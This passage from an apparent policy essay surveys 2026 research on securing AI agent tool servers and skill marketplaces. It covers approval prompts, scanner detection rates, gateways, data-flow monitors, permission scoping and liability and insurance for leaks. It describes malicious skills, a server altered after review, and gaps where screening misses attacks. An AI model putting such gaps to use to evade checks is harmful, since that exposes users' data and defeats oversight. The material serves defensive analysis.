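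Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested different prompts on 80 volunteers. With an ordinary prompt, participants approved 55.0% of unsafe requests. With a fuller one, which repeated the user's original instruction and explained the combined effect of the agent's steps, they approved 24.2%. The fuller prompt raised the median decision time from 16.3 to 33.2 seconds, and participants also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. If the bookkeeper sends 40 invoices a month, this adds about 11 minutes, which is a small burden as long as the bookkeeper keeps reading the prompts.

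The studies' results probably differ partly because participants saw unsafe behavior at different rates. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, as were more than a third of the actions in Yan's, so participants had good reason to stay alert. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is closer to daily work.

Users also depend on the host's maker to show them what they are approving. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* that five of seven MCP clients did no fixed checks on tool descriptions. In some approval windows, users had to scroll sideways to see long inputs in full. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files and found that user review played a part in 105. In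 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt did not make the effect of the action clear.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. A host's maker can improve an approval prompt once for all its users. Where a better prompt would help, the maker can therefore usually prevent the harm more cheaply than users can. But a better prompt would not have revealed the copying of the invoices.

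### What registry screening catches

Most measurements of registry screening concern skills, whose files a scanner can read. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. The table shows five of them. ClawHub's engine uses fixed rules, and each of the other four is shown with the language model that gave it the best overall score.

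| Detector | Marketplaces that use it | Malicious skills blocked | Harmless skills blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own engine | ClawHub | 7.4% | 0% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | ClawHub | 86.1% | 8.5% |
| skillspector | ClawHub, SkillMD | 94.2% | 22.2% |
| skill-scanner | SkillMD | 95.1% | 17.8% |
| skill-vetter | None | 93.0% | 6.3% |

A scan with a language model cost between $0.0004 and $0.55 per skill, so cost is a poor reason not to scan. More expensive scans were not reliably better. Detectors often identified the suspicious part of a malicious skill but did not flag the skill, because they rated that part as minor or harmless. They also blocked harmless skills for ordinary behaviour, such as sending an access key to the service that issued it.

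These false alarms are the larger burden. Suppose a marketplace lists 10,000 skills and, as in the invoice example, one in 500 is malicious. At the rates in the table, skill-scanner would block 19 of the 20 malicious skills and nearly 1,800 harmless ones. At $200 per review, checking the blocked skills would cost about $359,000, or $36 per listed skill. That is much cheaper than reviewing every skill, and probably worth it for skills with many users, but a free marketplace run by volunteers may not have the money.

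Some scanning services raise few false alarms but miss most attacks. *MalSkillBench* (2026) tested VirusTotal, which ClawHub brought in after the malicious skills appeared, and found that it caught 21.6% of 3,944 malicious skills and wrongly flagged only four of 4,000 harmless ones. The strongest scanner in the same test caught 98.4% but flagged 937 harmless skills. In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), one scanner with few false alarms caught 2.5% of the malicious skills and another caught none.

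Combining scanners is hard because they disagree. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five of them on 27,111 skills. Of the 8,402 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 6,032 were flagged by only one. A marketplace that blocked every skill flagged by any scanner would lose nearly a third of its skills.

Existing screening also has gaps. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that already had security checks. There is less evidence for tool servers. The closest figure comes from a test by OX Security, in which nine of 11 marketplaces accepted a malicious server.

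The timing of a check also matters. In *MCP-DPT*, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) sorted 49 kinds of attack by the earliest point at which somebody could stop them. They point out that a registry can check only fixed information when a server is submitted, so a single scan would have missed the later change to the impostor Postmark server. At the prices above, scanning all 16 versions would have cost less than $10 and might have caught the change, because the copying code was in the package.

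### Gateways in front of tool servers

*MCPGuard* (2025) describes a gateway that logs each call with its context, limits how many calls an agent can make, checks access tokens and searches the inputs for known signs of an attack. According to Dhamsania, the main advantage is that the same rules apply to every server instead of depending on each server's developer.

A gateway can also add a step that MCP lacks. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) explains that the protocol has no point at which a host decides whether a server may provide tools. Accepting a server therefore means accepting any tools it adds later. A company could use its gateway to admit only approved servers and to hold back new tools until somebody has looked at them. Automated checks at the gateway need not cause much delay, since Aegis's check before each call took a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

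A gateway handles only the call and the reply, so it could not have detected the supplier's machine sending a copy of an invoice elsewhere.

Even judging a tool from the information available to the gateway is difficult. Yan built a small gateway that used a language model to sort tools by likely consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. When a rule prohibited one kind of action, the gateway let through 14% of the tools that could perform it and blocked 4% of the tools that could not. Referring doubtful cases to the user reduced the first figure to 11% but raised the second to 7%. All the tools had ordinary descriptions, so a supplier who set out to deceive the gateway might get prohibited tools through more often.

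A monitor that follows data through several steps can catch more violations. In a separate test of their system, Hossain and colleagues used a monitor that recorded which earlier files each new file came from, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, the share of runs in which one agent caused a prohibited effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. In these cases, the agent itself was about to do something wrong, which a gateway is well placed to detect.

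Nobody seems to have published how often gateways in daily use stop a harmful server, or what running one costs a small firm. Rostamzadeh and colleagues compared 13 defences, including several gateways, but judged them by their design without testing them.

### What narrower permissions cost

Narrower permissions limit the damage even when nobody notices that a component is bad. In principle, many permissions could be removed. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's finding that accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a test in which six of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of cases.

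It is hard to predict which permissions a task will need. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) used invented office tasks to compare limits based on an employee's department with limits chosen for each task. Department limits removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted exposure. Adding limits for each task raised this to 84.4%, but 21% of the tasks then lost a permission they needed. Noyan had decided beforehand that a practical system should keep that figure below 10%.

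Checking each call can interfere less with harmless tasks than removing tools in advance. *NOMOS* (2026) tested both defences on an agent. With no defence, the agent completed 79.2% of harmless tasks, and 46.5% of attacks on it succeeded.

| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 46.5% |
| Remove tools the task seems not to need | 58.3% | 11.8% |
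| Check each call against a written policy | 70.8% | 0% |

*CapLite* (2026) found a similar trade-off in tests on small models. Under attack, agents completed 5.9 to 11.6 percentage points more tasks with three looser defences than with CapLite's own strict defence. But the looser defences let through between 214 and 676 attacks, while the strict one let through none.

The trade-off may not be permanent. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model to use only the authority each task required. The share of test runs it completed safely rose from 64.4% to 98.5%. The researchers had defined in advance what authority was sufficient for each task, which a plumbing firm could not easily do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed criteria for evaluating such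 limits, and recommends that researchers count wrongly refused actions, delay and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. For now, a court would have no standard figures for B when considering narrower permissions.

### When the cheapest preventer cannot pay

Making the least-cost avoider pay has the same weakness as making the supplier pay, because the avoider may also be anonymous, have no money or be beyond the court's reach. The rule then also fails to prevent future leaks, since someone who never expects to pay has no financial reason to take care.

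*Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests considering both a party's ability to prevent harm and its resources to remedy it. The same party need not have both. The law could let customers collect from the plumbing firm's insurer, and let the insurer recover the money from whoever could have prevented the leak cheaply.

Suppose the firm accepts one new server a year, with the same expected loss of $40, and an insurer charges $60 to cover it. If the firm agrees to use only servers that a marketplace has reviewed, and the reviewer catches half the bad ones, the expected loss falls to $20 and the insurer can charge $40. With thousands of such customers, the insurer can afford to find out which marketplaces review their servers properly. Calabresi suggested that when nobody can identify the least-cost avoider, the costs should be charged to the party that can most cheaply bargain with the others to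 take precautions. An insurer or the maker of a large host fits that description much better than a plumbing firm.

Separating who pays from who could have prevented the harm does not make every payment a deterrent. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that making the person behind an AI agent pay "supplies no deterrence" where preventing the harm would have been impracticable. It proposes limited-liability companies for AI agents, though the human owners could still be liable under existing rules in many cases where they could have prevented the harm. The case for making a careful firm or its insurer pay the customers therefore has to rest on compensation rather than deterrence. *Acting with AI* (2026) sees a role for strict liability where the evidence needed to judge fault is unavailable, which may well be true of the invoices.

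Someone also has to bear any share of the damages that cannot be collected. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites a state statute that reallocates such shares among the other parties but exempts some of them. An insurer that expects to pay the shares of suppliers that have disappeared will charge higher premiums.

An insurer would struggle to set the price, because the chance that a server is malicious seems to vary enormously between marketplaces and no claims records for harm caused by tool servers appear to have been published. A marketplace could make the risk easier to insure by requiring suppliers to prove their legal identity or leave a deposit before it lists them. That would keep out some honest volunteers, but it would give the insurer someone to recover money from.
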